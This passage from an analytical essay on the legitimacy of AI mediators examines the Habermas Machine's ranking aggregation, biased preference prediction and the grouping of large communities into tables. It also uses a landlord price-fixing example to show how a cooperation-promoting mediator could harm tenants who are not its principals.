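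Tessler and colleagues argue that designers should build fairness into each part of the system, of which the method for combining rankings is the most visible. An earlier version used formulas ranging from a utilitarian one to a "Rawlsian" one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. These formulas need a common scale for people's preferences, and participants could exploit them by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Rankings avoid both problems, and a designer who wanted to amplify minority views could do so openly by changing the voting method.

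In the standards game, however, rankings don't help. A always prefers a higher value of p and B a lower one, so each pair of candidate values ties one to one. With the five firms described earlier, the higher value wins every comparison three votes to two, so the result is p = 1. The designer could change the method to protect the two firms in the minority, but would need the authority to do so.

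The second model can also be unfair if it predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Language models may do worse with people who write in nonstandard English or another language. Tessler and colleagues suggest training on more diverse data, asking people to clarify their views when the model is uncertain, and letting participants see and correct the predictions. A larger general-purpose model would not necessarily help. The original system's small, older model predicted preferences better than a much larger one because the researchers had trained it for the task.

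A fair election is of little use if all the candidates favor one side. The original system prevented only exact duplicates among its statements. If a generator offered our two firms only p = 0.8, 0.9 and 1, B would be at a disadvantage whichever option won the vote. Tessler and colleagues recommend that the candidates together reflect the group's range of views, while individual candidates explore different compromises.

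The experiments involved groups of up to five people. For a community of 1,000, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would combine the tables' statements within clusters of ten tables, then across the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage, which would make the process easier to check. But the grouping could affect the result. If every stage followed a simple majority, 216 well-placed people could determine the outcome, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The danger may be smaller in practice because the Habermas Machine looks for common ground instead of counting a single vote. Still, whoever assigns people to tables could have some influence.

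The firms could borrow one feature of this system, the chance to criticize a proposal before it takes effect. A mediator might draft several rules, explain what each would mean for A and B, and revise them in response to objections. If both firms endorsed one, it would have a much better claim to legitimacy than a value the designer had set without telling them. If they didn't, they would still need a procedure for deciding.

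### People outside the agreement

Even the free consent of every principal is not enough to make the choice of rule legitimate if their agreement harms others. Suppose two landlords face a prisoner's dilemma in which "defecting" means keeping rents low to attract tenants and "cooperating" means raising them. Mutual cooperation would benefit both landlords at their tenants' expense.

| | Landlord 1 | Landlord 2 | Tenants | Total |
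|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep rents low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both raise rents | 2 | 2 | −5 | −1 |

As before, a mediator that acts for both landlords can raise both rents if both delegate and keep its client's rent low if only one does. Both landlords gain equally, and neither has a reason to leave. The sum rule, the minimum rule, and the Nash solution with low rents as the fallback all favor the higher rents. None of these rules counts the tenants' loss of 5, because the tenants are not principals.

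Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this danger in CoopEval's impact statement, warning that cooperation may be undesirable for society when the cooperating agents disregard others' interests, as in collusion. A mediator that is better at getting rivals to cooperate could also be more useful to a cartel.

None of the three grounds of legitimacy justifies the landlords' plan to the tenants. The tenants have not consented and had no part in the procedure. They also cannot refuse, because they take no action that the mediator depends on. Raz's account does not help the landlords much either. The reasons that apply to people include moral and legal ones, so a mediator that makes price-fixing easier may increase the landlords' profits without helping them do what they have most reason to do.

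A designer could respond by counting outsiders in the selection rule. Suppose the firms' customers get 1 if both adopt X and 3 if both adopt Y. The expected total is then

(2 + 2p) + (2 − p) + (3 − 2p) = 7 − p,

so the sum rule selects p = 0 instead of p = 1. A decision about whose payoffs to include has reversed the result, and someone has to make that decision before applying any rule.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the related point in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that any claim that an AI system represents people's differing preferences must specify whose preferences define success. They also show how an average can mislead. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer some option. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.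 A mediator that considered only what "customers" want on average could make the same mistake.

Companies' published rules offer outsiders some protection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's aims. Under the 2026 version, Newsroom America reports, models should stay within fixed safety limits, consider the harm their actions could predictably cause, and take account of the situation of the people they affect. A mediator that followed this guidance would have reason to refuse the landlords if it recognized what they were doing. It might not recognize this if each landlord asked only for help in setting a competitive rent.

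A ban on any agreement that makes an outsider worse off would go too far. If A and B make their products compatible, a rival may lose sales, but few people would give the rival a veto. The rival loses because customers have a better alternative, whereas the landlords harm their tenants by no longer competing. Competition law tries to distinguish these cases by examining how firms gain from an agreement, which the payoffs alone do not show.
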